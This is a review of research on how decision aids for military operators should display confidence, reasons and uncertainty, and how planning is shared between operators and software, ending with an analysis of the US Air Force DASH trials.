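In Price's own experiment, participants chose prescription drug plans with the help of an aid that showed its confidence in various forms, including numbers, bars, colours and faces. None of these displays improved trust or performance compared with no display. Choosing a drug plan is very different from flying through ice, and Price suggests that the type of decision may determine whether a confidence display is useful. Designers should therefore compare a new display with no display at all, as well as with other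 designs.

### Friend, foe or unknown

Combat-identification aids help soldiers tell friends from enemies. In one design, a device on the rifle signals a transponder on the other soldier's helmet, and a correct reply identifies a friend. If there is no reply, the aid displays "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed.

*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) describes a 2009 experiment by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands with such an aid. The aid was always right when it identified a friend, but "unknown" was ambiguous. Half the participants were told how likely an "unknown" was to be a real target, a probability called the positive predictive value. Disclosing it had a positive effect on trust and reliance.

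This probability depends on the mix of friends and enemies in the area as well as on the aid. Suppose that one friendly transponder in five fails. Among 50 friends and 50 enemies, the aid would label 60 people "unknown", and 83% of them would be enemies. Among 90 friends and 10 enemies, it would label 28 people "unknown", and only 36% would be enemies. A soldier who learned the first figure in training and relied on it in the second setting would risk shooting friends, even though the aid had not changed.

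In 2011, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson compared ways of displaying the probability. They showed it as a pie chart or a random mesh, either combined with the aid's other information or separate from it. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately, and were better at telling targets from non-targets, with the mesh and with the combined display. Combining the information may have helped because a soldier aiming at someone has little time to look elsewhere for the probability.

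A well-placed display does not always help. In a 2017 experiment by Fletcher and colleagues, participants looked for targets in simulated sonar returns. Rings on the screen showed how likely each return was to be a target, but they did not improve participants' overall ability to distinguish targets from noise.

### Which probability to show

Some of these mixed results may have arisen because the studies showed people different probabilities. Du and colleagues tested this with 60 university students, who used a joystick to keep a simulated swarm of drones level while also looking for a person in photographs from the drones. They could see only one task at a time. A detector gave a "Danger" alert when it found someone and was silent otherwise. Participants could act on its output or switch screens to check the photographs.

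Each participant used a weaker detector and a stronger one. Three groups received different but accurate descriptions of the same detectors. The table gives the results for the weaker detector.

| Information shown | Share of silences accepted without checking | Combined score out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 54% of alerts and 92% of silences are right | 84% | 10.97 |
| 74% of all responses are right | 47% | 10.58 |
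| The detector alerts for 87% of threats and stays silent for 69% of safe scenes | 38% | 9.93 |

The first row gives predictive values, which are the chances that an alert or a silence is correct. The last row gives the hit rate and the correct rejection rate, which are how often the detector responds correctly when a threat is present or absent. Participants given these rates also needed to know how common threats were, and nobody had told them. They checked more silences than necessary, which left less time for steering. The three groups ranked in the same order with the stronger detector, accepting 91%, 80% and 60% of silences.

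The benefit was in steering, as the groups did not differ significantly in how accurately they detected threats. Their trust ratings did not differ significantly either, so the most useful description could not have been identified from a questionnaire. The combined score was significantly lower with hit and correct rejection rates than with either of the other two descriptions, which differed little from each other.

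Du and colleagues treat the predictive value as the ideal acceptance rate. Silences were 92% reliable, so by that standard participants should have accepted 92% of them. But someone who checks 8% of silences at random will miss most of the unreported threats. Unless participants have some sign of which silences are doubtful, they should check all of them or none, depending on how harmful a missed threat is compared with the lost steering time.

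Du and colleagues cite research showing that people reason more accurately with counts than with probabilities, so "54 of every 100 alerts are real" may work better than "54%". However, predictive values go out of date when threats become more or less common, as in the combat-identification example. Hit rates do not, which may be one reason manufacturers quote them.

### How the display can mislead

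Suppose an aid displays 90% confidence in plans that are right only 75% of the time, and the operator alone is right 80% of the time. If the operator believes the display, they will follow the aid and be right five percentage points less often than if they had decided alone. An adversary who feeds an aid false data may be able to distort its displayed confidence as well as its recommendation.

People respond strongly to displayed confidence. Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each, then gave them an aid's confidence that a target was present. The aid was well calibrated, meaning that at each confidence level, the share of images containing a target matched the stated confidence. The table shows the results for the clearer images.

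| Aid's confidence that a target is present | Images containing a target, out of 24 | Average number of times students reported a target | False-alarm rate on images without a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 18 | 18.4 | 63% |
| 50% | 12 | 12.5 | 40% |
| 25% | 6 | 8.2 | 26% |

The false-alarm rate was 36% without the aid and rose to 63% at the 75% level. Spain and Bliss describe this rise as a drawback of showing confidence and compare it to automation bias. But under signal detection theory, people should require less evidence when a target is more likely, which increases false alarms. The 75% level also had only six images without a target, so a 63% rate means about four false alarms, compared with nearly five among the 18 such images at the 25% level.

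The students could have been right more often by following the aid more closely. Their averages imply that they were right on about 70% of the images at both the 75% and 25% levels. If they had always reported a target at 75% and never at 25%, they would have been right on 75% of those images. This strategy works because the calculation counts false alarms and misses equally. If a false alarm meant firing on civilians, reporting a target at 75% confidence could be far too risky.

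The way an aid is described can change how people respond to the confidence it displays. Spain and Bliss told some students that the aid was advanced and others that it was obsolete. When the images were poor and the aid was 75% confident, students reported an average of 20.3 targets if they had been told it was advanced and 17.8 if they had been told it was obsolete. The displayed confidence was equally accurate for both groups, so the description led some students to give it too much weight or others too little.

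The display may also change operators' confidence in their own judgement. Suppose an operator is right 75% of the time and an aid 80% of the time on a choice between two equally likely options. If they reach the same answer independently, there is a 92% chance that it is right. But if the operator saw the aid's answer first and adopted it, the chance is still 80%. An operator who then feels more certain because the two agree is counting the aid's answer twice.

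Spain and Bliss's students rated their confidence only after seeing the aid's, so their ratings do not show how sure they would have been without it. Where there is time, as in mission planning, asking operators for their own judgement before showing them the aid's would keep the two separate.

### Showing a cue only when trust seems wrong

A confidence display that is always on screen takes attention even when the operator is using the aid well. In *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, Okamura and Yamada observe that many researchers have studied continuous displays but few have studied how to detect and correct poor trust calibration. They propose a method that detects overtrust and undertrust so that the system can present a cue when one is needed. In an experiment published in 2020, they found that every type of cue they tried improved calibration compared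 with no cue.

In the radar example, such a system might detect that an operator has accepted several recommendations in a row on jammed tracks, where the operator is more accurate than the aid. It would then prompt the operator to check the next one. If the operator kept overriding the aid on clear tracks, the system would show how reliable the aid is on those tracks.

Akash and colleagues used feedback control in their work on the building-search robot. Just as a thermostat measures the temperature and adjusts the heating, their system estimates a person's trust and workload from that person's decisions and response times, then adjusts how much information it shows with the next recommendation. Extra information can help a person judge the advice but takes longer to read, so the best amount depends on both estimates.

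The model's weakness is how it measures trust. It would count participants who sensibly refused light armour as distrustful, so a controller that tried to raise trust would encourage them to make worse decisions. To avoid this, the system would have to compare the expected results of following the aid and of choosing the person's alternative, including the harm each error would cause.

That comparison requires a good estimate of the operator's own accuracy, which an aid in the field will rarely have. The system may also fail to detect overtrust. Operators who have learned to expect a warning may assume that a recommendation without one is safe, and check less than they would if a confidence figure were always displayed.

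## Showing the operator why: experiments with teams of drones

A confidence figure can warn an operator that a recommendation may be wrong, but the operator needs to see some of the aid's reasoning to find out what the mistake might be. *The Effect of Information Level on Human-Agent Interaction for Route Planning* (Wright, Boyce and colleagues, 2015) cites a US Navy programme in which operators sometimes doubted automated plans because they could not understand the reasons for them. Such an operator may reject a good plan, or accept a bad one because nothing on the screen gives a specific reason to object.

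Researchers call an aid transparent to the extent that it shows its current state, reasons, predictions and uncertainty. In most military experiments on transparency, one person is in charge of several drones or ground robots, and an aid recommends which vehicle to send or which route to take.

### Three levels of explanation

Many of these experiments use a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) adapts the model from Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person first notices what is relevant around them, then understands what it means as a whole, then predicts what will happen next. The Army model divides what an operator needs to know about an aid in the same way. Level 1 covers the aid's current state, its goal and the action it proposes. Level 2 covers the reasons for that action,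 including the constraints the aid took into account. Level 3 covers the aid's predictions and how uncertain they are.

Suppose an operator needs a drone to identify an unknown boat in fog. A small drone is 5 kilometres from the boat and a larger one is 12 kilometres away, but the aid recommends the larger one.

| Level | What the screen shows | What the operator can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Current state and plan | The larger drone's position, fuel and proposed route | Whether the drone is free and the route is open |
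| 2. Reasons | There is fog over the boat, and only the larger drone has a thermal camera | Whether the fog is still there and the camera works |
| 3. Predictions and uncertainty | Arrival in 8 minutes and an 80% chance of identifying the boat, but the effect of fog on the drone's speed is uncertain | Whether 8 minutes is soon enough, and whether a delay would matter |

With level 1 alone, the recommendation looks like a mistake, because the aid has not chosen the nearer drone. If a patrol then reports that the fog has lifted, an operator who can see the aid's reasons knows at once that there is no longer a reason to prefer the larger drone, and can send the nearer one. Someone who sees only the plan may not realise that the weather report affects the choice.

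A decision aid can show its reasons graphically instead of in text. Chen and colleagues describe a design in which a vehicle's icon is larger if it can reach the target sooner and more solid if its equipment suits the task. The operator can see at a glance when the closest vehicle lacks the right equipment.

An operator may not need all three levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time could make a good enough decision from the proposed action and its predicted outcome, without the reasons. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, pointed out that nobody had tested this suggestion.

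Under the model, trust in an aid should fall if the extra information reveals that the aid is unreliable, so transparency need not raise trust. Chen and colleagues judge a display by whether operators accept the aid's right recommendations and reject its wrong ones. They also expected a drawback, since operators would have more to read.

### Two plans for each mission

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which participants gave orders to a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For every mission, the aid recommended one plan and offered a second choice. According to Bhaskara, participants received four intelligence messages before each mission, two of them relevant to it. They then weighed the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities, and accepted the recommended plan or chose the alternative.

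Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The plainest showed only the plans. Another added the reasons, in a text box and a wheel-shaped graphic with a wedge for each factor. The fullest also showed uncertainty by making a wedge or a vehicle icon transparent and adding a line of text such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

The recommended plan was wrong in three of every eight missions. Outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence, made it wrong, so participants could catch the errors by comparing the plan with what they knew. The first two columns of results in the table come from Bhaskara's account of the experiment, and the last two follow from them.

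| Display | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected | All decisions correct | All recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% | 64% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% | 67% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% | 63% |

Showing participants the reasons for a plan helped them accept good plans and reject bad ones. Also showing them the uncertainty raised correct rejections by another 14 percentage points but made no significant difference to correct acceptances. Seeing a doubt about one factor seems to have prompted people to question bad plans without making them less willing to accept good ones.

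With all three displays, participants accepted close to 62.5% of recommendations, which was also the share that were right. They became neither more compliant nor more sceptical, but they got better at telling which recommendations to follow, with a sensitivity (d′) of roughly 0.8, 1.6 and 2.1 for the three displays. Even with the fullest display, though, they accepted almost one wrong recommendation in five.

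Participants rated their trust in the aid's handling of information separately from their trust in its suggestions. Trust in its handling of information did not differ between displays. Mercado and colleagues had expected this because the supporting information was always accurate. Trust in its suggestions was higher with the fullest display than with plans only, and the display with reasons alone did not differ significantly from either, although the suggestions were wrong equally often with every display. Participants may have been rating how useful the aid was to them, which improved once they could spot its errors.

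Neither workload nor response time increased with transparency, although earlier research had found that both rose when performance improved. Perhaps the reasons saved participants from working out for themselves how the two plans compared, which would have offset the extra reading.

### Adding predictions and stating assumptions

*Intelligent Agent Transparency* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2016) evaluated another interface for managing unmanned vehicles, based on the same model. All three displays included reasons. The second added a prediction of how well each plan would do on time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage, and the third added both this prediction and information about uncertainty.

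The uncertainty statements paired each doubt with the assumption the aid had made to deal with it. For example, participants read that the length of a search was uncertain and that the aid assumed the man would be found quickly. Stating the assumption helps an operator more than stating the doubt alone, because an operator who has read that the man is hiding can see that the plan depends on something unlikely.

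Performance and participants' reliance on key parts of the interface both increased when the display showed uncertainty. Bhaskara adds that participants accepted correct recommendations most often with the fullest display and least often with reasons alone, but that the paper did not report whether these differences were statistically significant. The result therefore agrees with Mercado's experiment but is only weak additional evidence.

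Participants seemed to find the interface less usable when it showed uncertainty, even though they did better with it. A navy that chose between these displays based on crews' preferences might buy the less effective one. But in Mercado's experiment, usability ratings rose when the display gave reasons and did not fall when it added uncertainty, so the drop may have come from how Stowers and colleagues presented uncertainty.

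### The Australian experiments

Researchers in Australia have studied transparency with a simpler task that participants repeat many times. Participants see a map with a search area and two uninhabited vehicles, each of which may travel by air, land or sea, and choose the better vehicle for the mission. An aid called the Recommender compares the vehicles' capabilities, such as fuel consumption, allows for the environment and recommends one. Each participant completed 120 missions in one experiment and 150 in another, compared with 24 in Mercado's. An aid that is right 75% of the time makes about 30 errors in 120 missions, which is enough to measure fairly well how good each person is at catching them.

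*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* compared two displays for an aid of that reliability. The plainer one showed how much importance the aid gave to each capability, and the fuller one also showed how it made its calculations. Some participants also saw the aid's confidence rating. The fuller display made people more accurate in deciding when to use the advice, but the confidence rating did not, probably because a low rating only signals that a recommendation needs checking, while the calculations show operators where to look.

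When planning a later experiment, the researchers expected the fuller display to raise accuracy by 0.43 standard deviations, a moderate gain they estimated from their own earlier results. If scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people with the fuller display would then score above the average for the plainer one.

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues separated the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the information around it in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. Some decisions came with a recommendation and others did not, and the amount of additional information was either medium or high. More information improved participants' decisions only when they had a recommendation, although they seemed to scrutinise the information more when they had none. The researchers had predicted that more information would help most without a recommendation, since participants then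 had to find the answer alone. Checking a proposed answer against the facts may be easier than working one out from them.

Overall, participants with more information also decided faster, reported less workload and more trust, and rated the system as more usable. These improvements are poor evidence of better decisions, because the extra information did not make people more accurate when they had no recommendation.

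### Time pressure and decision risk

In 2017 Bhaskara called for research on whether time pressure or extra work would cancel the benefits of transparency. The evidence on decision speed is fairly encouraging. Besides the results from Mercado and Gegoff, the review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes studies in which transparent displays led operators to start evasive manoeuvres sooner when a drone met a hazard, and to check plans faster in a joint helicopter and drone mission. But in one of two experiments on choosing routes for a squad, Wright and colleagues found that people took longer at each decision point when they had more information.

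An air-defence operator with 15 seconds to decide might not read the reasons at all, even if decisions are faster on average. A colour or symbol may then be more practical than text. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which green, yellow or red marked how reliable each of the aid's sources was. When the task was demanding, participants' performance fell less with these colours than without them.

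The right amount of explanation also depends on how serious a mistake would be. Choosing the wrong drone wastes some fuel on a routine patrol, but could lead to a death in a search for a missing sailor. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, published in 2025, showed participants the risk attached to each decision and examined whether operators should choose how much explanation to see. Choice would let them skip the details when little is at stake. But operators who wrongly trust a recommendation may not open the reasons for it, and so miss information that would have changed their minds.

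### When the aid becomes more or less reliable

Transparency is worth less as an aid becomes more accurate, because there are fewer errors to catch. The table applies the acceptance and rejection rates from Mercado's experiment to aids of different accuracy. It assumes that these rates would stay the same however accurate the aid was.

| How the operator decides | Aid right 62.5% of the time | Aid right 75% of the time | Aid right 90% of the time |
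|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts | 62.5% | 75% | 90% |
| Reviews plans only | 68% | 71% | 74% |
| Reviews plans and reasons | 80% | 82% | 85% |
| Reviews plans, reasons and uncertainty | 86% | 87% | 88% |

On these figures, when operators see only the plan, reviewing it is better than accepting every plan only if the aid is right less than about 70% of the time. Showing the aid's reasons raises that limit to about 84%, and showing its uncertainty raises it to 88%. Above the limit, operators would reject more good plans than bad ones. In practice, they would probably accept more plans from an aid they knew to be good, and they may still want to review every plan if wrongly accepting one does much more harm than wrongly rejecting one.

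*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* examines how people adjust to an aid's reliability. Each of its 193 participants worked with an aid of either low or high reliability, and with either medium or high transparency. Because each person used an aid with only one level of reliability, the experiment can show how people adapt to a good aid or a poor one, but not how they respond when jamming degrades a good aid mid-mission, which is the harder problem for a crew.

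### When more information did not help

In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) had 45 students watch a simulated ground robot travel with a squad of soldiers and answer questions about it. One group of 15 saw only icons showing the current state of the robot's battery, communications, sensors and mechanical parts. A second group also saw zones where shelling, jamming or rough ground might hinder the robot, or where conditions would help it. The third saw the zones, how uncertain they were, and predictions of the robot's state at the end of the route.

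The three groups scored almost the same on the four questions that all of them could answer from their screens, averaging 78.2%, 78.4% and 76.0%. A combined test of the four questions found a significant difference among the groups, but no comparison between two displays was significant. On this evidence, explanations did not improve general awareness of the robot.

However, the researchers left out questions that participants could not answer from the plainest display. When asked why the robot's resources had fallen, the group with status icons scored 31%, the group with zones 86% and the group with predictions 79%. Leaving this question out was fair to the participants, but it removed the most direct evidence that people learn an aid's reasons when they can see them.

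Trust rose during the session only in the group that saw the zones without predictions or uncertainty, from 57.2 to 60.7 points. This pattern was only just statistically significant and did not appear in a different questionnaire. When the researchers asked which parts of the screen were useful, 12 of the 15 people with the fullest display named the basic status icons, and none named the predictions or the uncertainty. Those participants may have ignored most of the additional information. They also had no recommendation to accept or reject. Boyce and colleagues consider the experiment better suited as a pilot for larger ones.

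Results from other work on robots are mixed. *The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction* (2015) reports that transparency helped people calibrate their trust without excessive workload but did not support their situation awareness. In a 2016 experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, which Bhaskara reviewed, showing people predicted outcomes helped them understand a robot's reasons and anticipate what would happen. When the display also showed uncertainty, people no longer did significantly better than those given less information.

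More information can also lead people to focus on the wrong things. In the squad-routing experiments, many of the participants given the most information preferred sources that were unsuitable for the mission. When the squad included a robot, people who saw predictions used more of its fuel than people who saw only the resources each route would need.

### How the age of a report undid the benefit

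*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the clearest warning. Participants supervised a convoy of a crewed vehicle, a drone and a ground robot. An aid recommended six route changes in each of three missions, and 12 of the 18 recommendations were right. Command sent messages telling participants whether a hazard on the map was real or had cleared. Meanwhile, participants had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions from command.

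In the first experiment, 20 people saw only that the aid recommended a change. Another 20 also saw the reason, such as dense fog. The last 20 saw the reason and how old the report behind it was, such as one hour.

People who saw the reason for a recommendation accepted fewer wrong recommendations than people who saw only the recommendation. They did not reject more right ones, so the reason did not simply make them suspicious. But people who saw both the reason and the age of the report accepted significantly more wrong recommendations than those who saw the reason alone. They did not accept significantly fewer than people who saw only the recommendation.

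Participants could not easily tell what to conclude from the age of a report, though it was accurate and seemed relevant. Fog reported an hour ago may have cleared or may be as thick as before. Wright and colleagues conclude that such ambiguous information encouraged complacency, meaning that people went along with the aid when they should have overridden it. Yet the people who saw the age of the report rated their trust in the aid highest, while those who saw only the reason caught the most errors and rated their trust lowest.

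Rovira's coloured display also accounted for the age of information, but converted that age into a reliability rating that participants could use directly. A designer of the convoy aid could similarly mark a fog report as out of date once fog in that area would normally have cleared.

In a second experiment, participants also received information about hazards on the alternative route. Showing them the aid's reasons then had little effect on complacency, perhaps because they could compare the routes themselves. Showing the age of the report still made performance worse. It also shortened decision times, another sign that people were checking less. In *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, Wright (2016) compares the two experiments and finds that people who knew about both routes rejected more recommendations whatever the aid showed. Giving operators better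 information about the situation can thus be an alternative to giving them more information about the aid.

### When reasons expose errors and when they persuade

Giving reasons for recommendations worked best in Mercado's experiment and the first convoy experiment, where participants had information that could contradict the recommendation and the reason helped them see which piece of it mattered. For example, an operator who sees "dense fog" given as the reason can tell that a message reporting that the fog has cleared is important.

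This does not work when the operator and the aid get their information from the same source. In the three-interceptor example, suppose the aid has misidentified the missiles and explains that it is sending two interceptors at the faster one because it carries the heavier warhead. The explanation fits the plan, so an operator with no other evidence about the warheads cannot spot the error and will probably feel more certain of a bad plan. Benk and Miller's finding that explanations lowered people's threshold suggests the same risk.

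An explanation can also be wrong about the plan. The supporting information in Mercado's experiment was always accurate, but an aid that uses a language model may give false information, like the note in Autenrieb and Ostermann's example.

Overall accuracy can hide this kind of persuasion. Suppose a new display raised correct acceptances from 76% to 89% but cut correct rejections from 55% to 42%. If five of every eight recommendations were right, overall accuracy would still rise from 68% to 71%, because agreeing with the aid is usually correct. The trial would look like a success even though operators accepted 58% of the aid's wrong recommendations, up from 45%.

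## How planning is shared between operator and machine

In most of the transparency experiments, the aid produced a recommendation before the operator had worked on the problem. Designers can instead have the aid check a plan the operator has written, or have the two build the plan together. The choice affects how well operators understand the plan they approve. An operator who picks a plan from a list has to work out afterwards, if there is time, why each missile was assigned as it was, which an operator who had assigned them all by hand would already know.

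| Division of work | What the operator does | What the aid does | Error that is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator plans, aid checks | Assigns each asset | Flags assignments that break a rule | A permitted plan that is much worse than the best one |
| Both build the plan | Sets priorities and edits drafts | Searches for a plan that fits the priorities | A fault in a part of the draft that the operator didn't edit |
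| Aid generates, operator chooses | Accepts or rejects complete plans | Produces one or more plans | A fault that every plan on the list shares |

### Matching missiles to planned missions

*Human-Automation Collaboration in Complex Multivariate Resource Allocation Decision Support Systems* (Cummings and Bruni, 2010) compares three designs that roughly correspond to these divisions. The task was to match Tomahawk cruise missiles aboard ships and submarines to planned missions.

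With the first design, planners worked from tables of raw data and matched missiles to missions themselves. The software sorted the tables, summarised progress and flagged missiles that were incompatible with a mission. The second design kept all of this and added Automatch, which searched for a plan using criteria that planners chose and ranked. Planners could keep the result, edit it, or change the criteria and search again. The third design replaced the tables with graphics and offered fewer criteria, so planners depended more on the software's search. They could still explore how changes would affect the finished plan. In all three designs, only the planner could approve a plan.

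Twenty US Navy personnel who would use such a tool in their work tested the designs. They performed worst with the third. Their performance with the first two did not differ significantly, although a test with 20 people could easily miss a moderate difference. Letting the software search therefore did not measurably hurt performance when planners could see the data and steer the search.

The third design also hid the raw data and used a different display, so its poor result doesn't prove that machine-led planning is worse. Cummings and Bruni found no division of work that was clearly best when they considered several measures together. They recommend choosing a design by weighing its benefits and drawbacks, including its effects on workload and the mission.

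### Ninety seconds to replan

New orders can arrive when a plan is nearly finished. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied this situation with 16 participants, mostly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The participants used a similar missile-matching tool that let them plan by hand or ask the software for a plan.

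There were more missions than missiles, and a missile's warhead and navigation equipment both had to suit its mission. Within those limits, participants tried to cover the most important missions, use the missiles most likely to hit, and choose the ships due back in port soonest. The researchers told participants during training that the software's plans always met both equipment requirements but were usually not the best possible.

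Each participant had five minutes to plan in each of two scenarios. In one scenario, new orders reversed the missions' order of priority with 90 seconds left to rebuild the plan. The odds of more frequent software use were twice as high in this scenario (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.4). The quality of the final plans did not differ significantly between the scenarios. The software may have made up for the lost time, or the time pressure may have been too mild to matter.

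Some participants refused to use the software because it was unfamiliar and they knew its plans were imperfect. They thought they could do better by hand. The researchers' observations suggest that the change of orders disrupted this group most. Others said afterwards that they should have used the software once the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think of it. Operators may therefore need to practise asking the software for a new plan before they face an emergency.

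The best result under time pressure came from a participant who considered the software's plan good enough, accepted it and then reassigned two missiles. One person's success is weak evidence, but the approach makes sense for this task because the plan already obeyed the fixed rules and the participant could spend the remaining seconds improving it.

Redirecting missiles already in flight is harder, because the operator must track them while considering a new plan. In the Tomahawk simulation by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, operators' awareness of the situation fell when they oversaw 16 missiles. An operator who has lost track of the situation has little basis for rejecting a bad retargeting recommendation, so the risk of automation bias is greatest when the operator most wants a quick answer.

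### Changing trust before a drone mission

When one operator supervises several drones, planning continues throughout the mission. The software recalculates the schedule as conditions change, and the operator decides when to intervene. In *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare, Cummings and Repenning (2015) tested whether operators' initial trust affects how well this collaboration works. Before the simulated missions, they primed three groups to have different levels of trust in the scheduling software.

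Priming changed operators' trust in the software at the start and during the missions. People who often played computer or video games were more inclined to overtrust the software. Among these gamers, system performance was 10% better for those primed to trust the software less than for those primed to trust it more.

This comparison doesn't show whether lowering trust helped or raising it did harm. It also covers only gamers using imperfect scheduling software. With a nearly perfect scheduler, the same priming might lead operators to interfere with good schedules, much as the warned officers in Daly's study rejected good recommendations. Clare and colleagues suggest repeating the priming during missions, but anyone doing this needs to know how good the software is at that moment.

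### When the aid's plan becomes the starting point

People who distrust a bad plan cannot always repair it. In *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman (2022) asked 247 online participants to check an aid's plans for sending trucks to delivery regions. A long-haul truck could cover up to three adjoining regions and a short-haul truck up to two. Participants saw how much revenue each region would bring and tried to maximise the total. They could revise the aid's plan as much as they liked, with no time limit.

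Participants completed four scenarios, each with a different aid. The aids' plans achieved 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of the best possible result, and the researchers made the flawed plans look plausible. Participants trusted the 40% aid significantly less than the perfect one, and their rankings of the aids by trustworthiness broadly followed the aids' accuracy. Yet their own plans were significantly worse with each of the three flawed aids than with the perfect one.

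Frame and colleagues suggest that the cause may be anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. For example, suppose drone A can reach a bridge in 30 minutes or a depot in 10, and drone B can reach the bridge in 10 minutes or the depot in 20. The aid sends A to the bridge and B to the depot, for a total of 50 minutes. Swapping them would cut the total to 20. But redirecting only one drone sends both to the same place, leaving none for the other. An operator who tries one change at a time may conclude that the aid's plan is the best available.

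However, the experiment can't confirm that anchoring was the cause, because it had no group that planned without an aid. Anyone who leaves a perfect plan alone gets a perfect score, so we would expect people to score higher with one even if flawed plans did no harm. To detect anchoring, researchers would need to show that people with a flawed plan do worse than people who start with a blank map.

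Other results suggest that any anchoring was limited. If participants had kept every plan unchanged, the aid's accuracy would have accounted for all the variation in their scores. Accuracy accounted for only 3% to 4% of the variation in the first two scenarios, and the relationship was no longer statistically significant in the last two. Trust also fell over the session, so participants may have come to rely on the aids less.

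Participants' revisions seem to have helped only a little. If the four aids appeared equally often, accepting every plan would have given an average of 70%. Participants averaged between 72.5% and 76.9%, depending on the scenario.

People who said they knew more about algorithms trusted the aids more (a correlation of 0.25) and planned worse (−0.34). Those who claimed more experience of route planning showed a similar pattern. Participants rated their own expertise, and many who claimed one kind also claimed the other, so the pattern may reflect overconfidence more than real expertise. The researchers gave some participants explanations of the algorithm but did not report whether these helped them catch errors.

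The truck and missile experiments suggest that an aid's draft is most useful when the operator knows which parts of it are reliable. Users of the missile-matching tool knew that the software's plan obeyed the fixed rules and only needed improving. Participants in the truck experiment had no such assurance, so they had to examine the whole plan.

### The first two DASH trials

The US Air Force's DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) trials mostly test the third division of work, in which aids generate options and people choose among them. In each trial, software teams develop aids alongside air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a battle. The battle managers then use the aids in simulated combat.

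The first trial took place in Las Vegas in April 2025, according to AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming*. The Air Force said that the aids made planning seven times faster without adding errors. But according to ExecutiveGov, battle managers completed a scenario without the aids and then a similar one with them, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. In the missile-matching experiment, Boussemart and colleagues found that people tended to do better in their second scenario. The researchers varied the order of the scenarios to reduce this problem, and the Air Force could do the same by having half the crews start with the aids.

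DASH 2, in July 2025, focused on choosing the best available weapon system for a target. Six companies and a team of Air Force software engineers took part. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) describes aids that turned each order into a ranked list of options, often with reasons. The options included aircraft, Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber operations.

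Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, told reporters that staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the aids produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates from these figures that the aids were about 400 times as fast per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the trials, told DefenseScoop that the aids made recommendations only 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many solutions. The two officers probably counted different things, so neither figure reliably measures how much sooner a commander could act.

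Claude also said that some of the aids' plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as not choosing the right kind of sensor for the weather. Ohlund said that the aids' error rates were similar to people's, which he considered notable after only two weeks of development. These statements can both be true, because an aid that makes errors at the same rate as people but produces 30 times as many options also produces 30 times as many bad ones.

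### How long it takes to check the options

Two companies' aids each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour, or about 300 options per problem, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). The table shows how long one person would need to check them. The last row uses the average time DASH 2 staff took to produce their own plan.

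| Time to check one option | 10 options | 300 options | 6,000 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 minute 40 seconds | 50 minutes | 17 hours |
| 1 minute | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 100 hours |
| 5 minutes 20 seconds | 53 minutes | 27 hours | 533 hours |

One person checking all 6,000 options within the hour would have 0.6 seconds for each. Allowing a minute for each would require 100 people.

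Checking even ten options can use up much of the time the aids save. If checking takes one minute per plan, producing and checking the aids' ten plans takes just over ten minutes, compared with 16 minutes for staff to produce three. If each check takes more than about 95 seconds, the aids save no time. This comparison is slightly unfair to the aids because it assumes nobody needs to check the staff's plans, although people who have built a plan have already considered many of its details.

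Operators would look at only the top of a ranked list, since reading even the first three options for each of 20 problems would take an hour at one minute per option. The ranking therefore determines which options they consider, and a faulty option may rank too high because of its fault. Suppose an aircraft with an ordinary camera is ten minutes from a target and one with radar is 25 minutes away. If cloud covers the target and the aid fails to account for it, the aid will rank the aircraft with the camera first because it can arrive sooner, even though its camera can't see through the cloud.

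Mistakenly rejecting a valid plan does less harm when the operator has a list of alternatives, because they can move on to the next one. When Mercado's participants could see an aid's reasons, they accepted 87% of valid plans and 33% of invalid ones. Suppose an operator judges plans as accurately, and 70% of those on the list are valid. If the operator works down the list and takes the first plan that seems acceptable, they will check 1.4 plans on average and end up with a valid one 86% of the time. Taking the first plan without checking would succeed 70% of the time.

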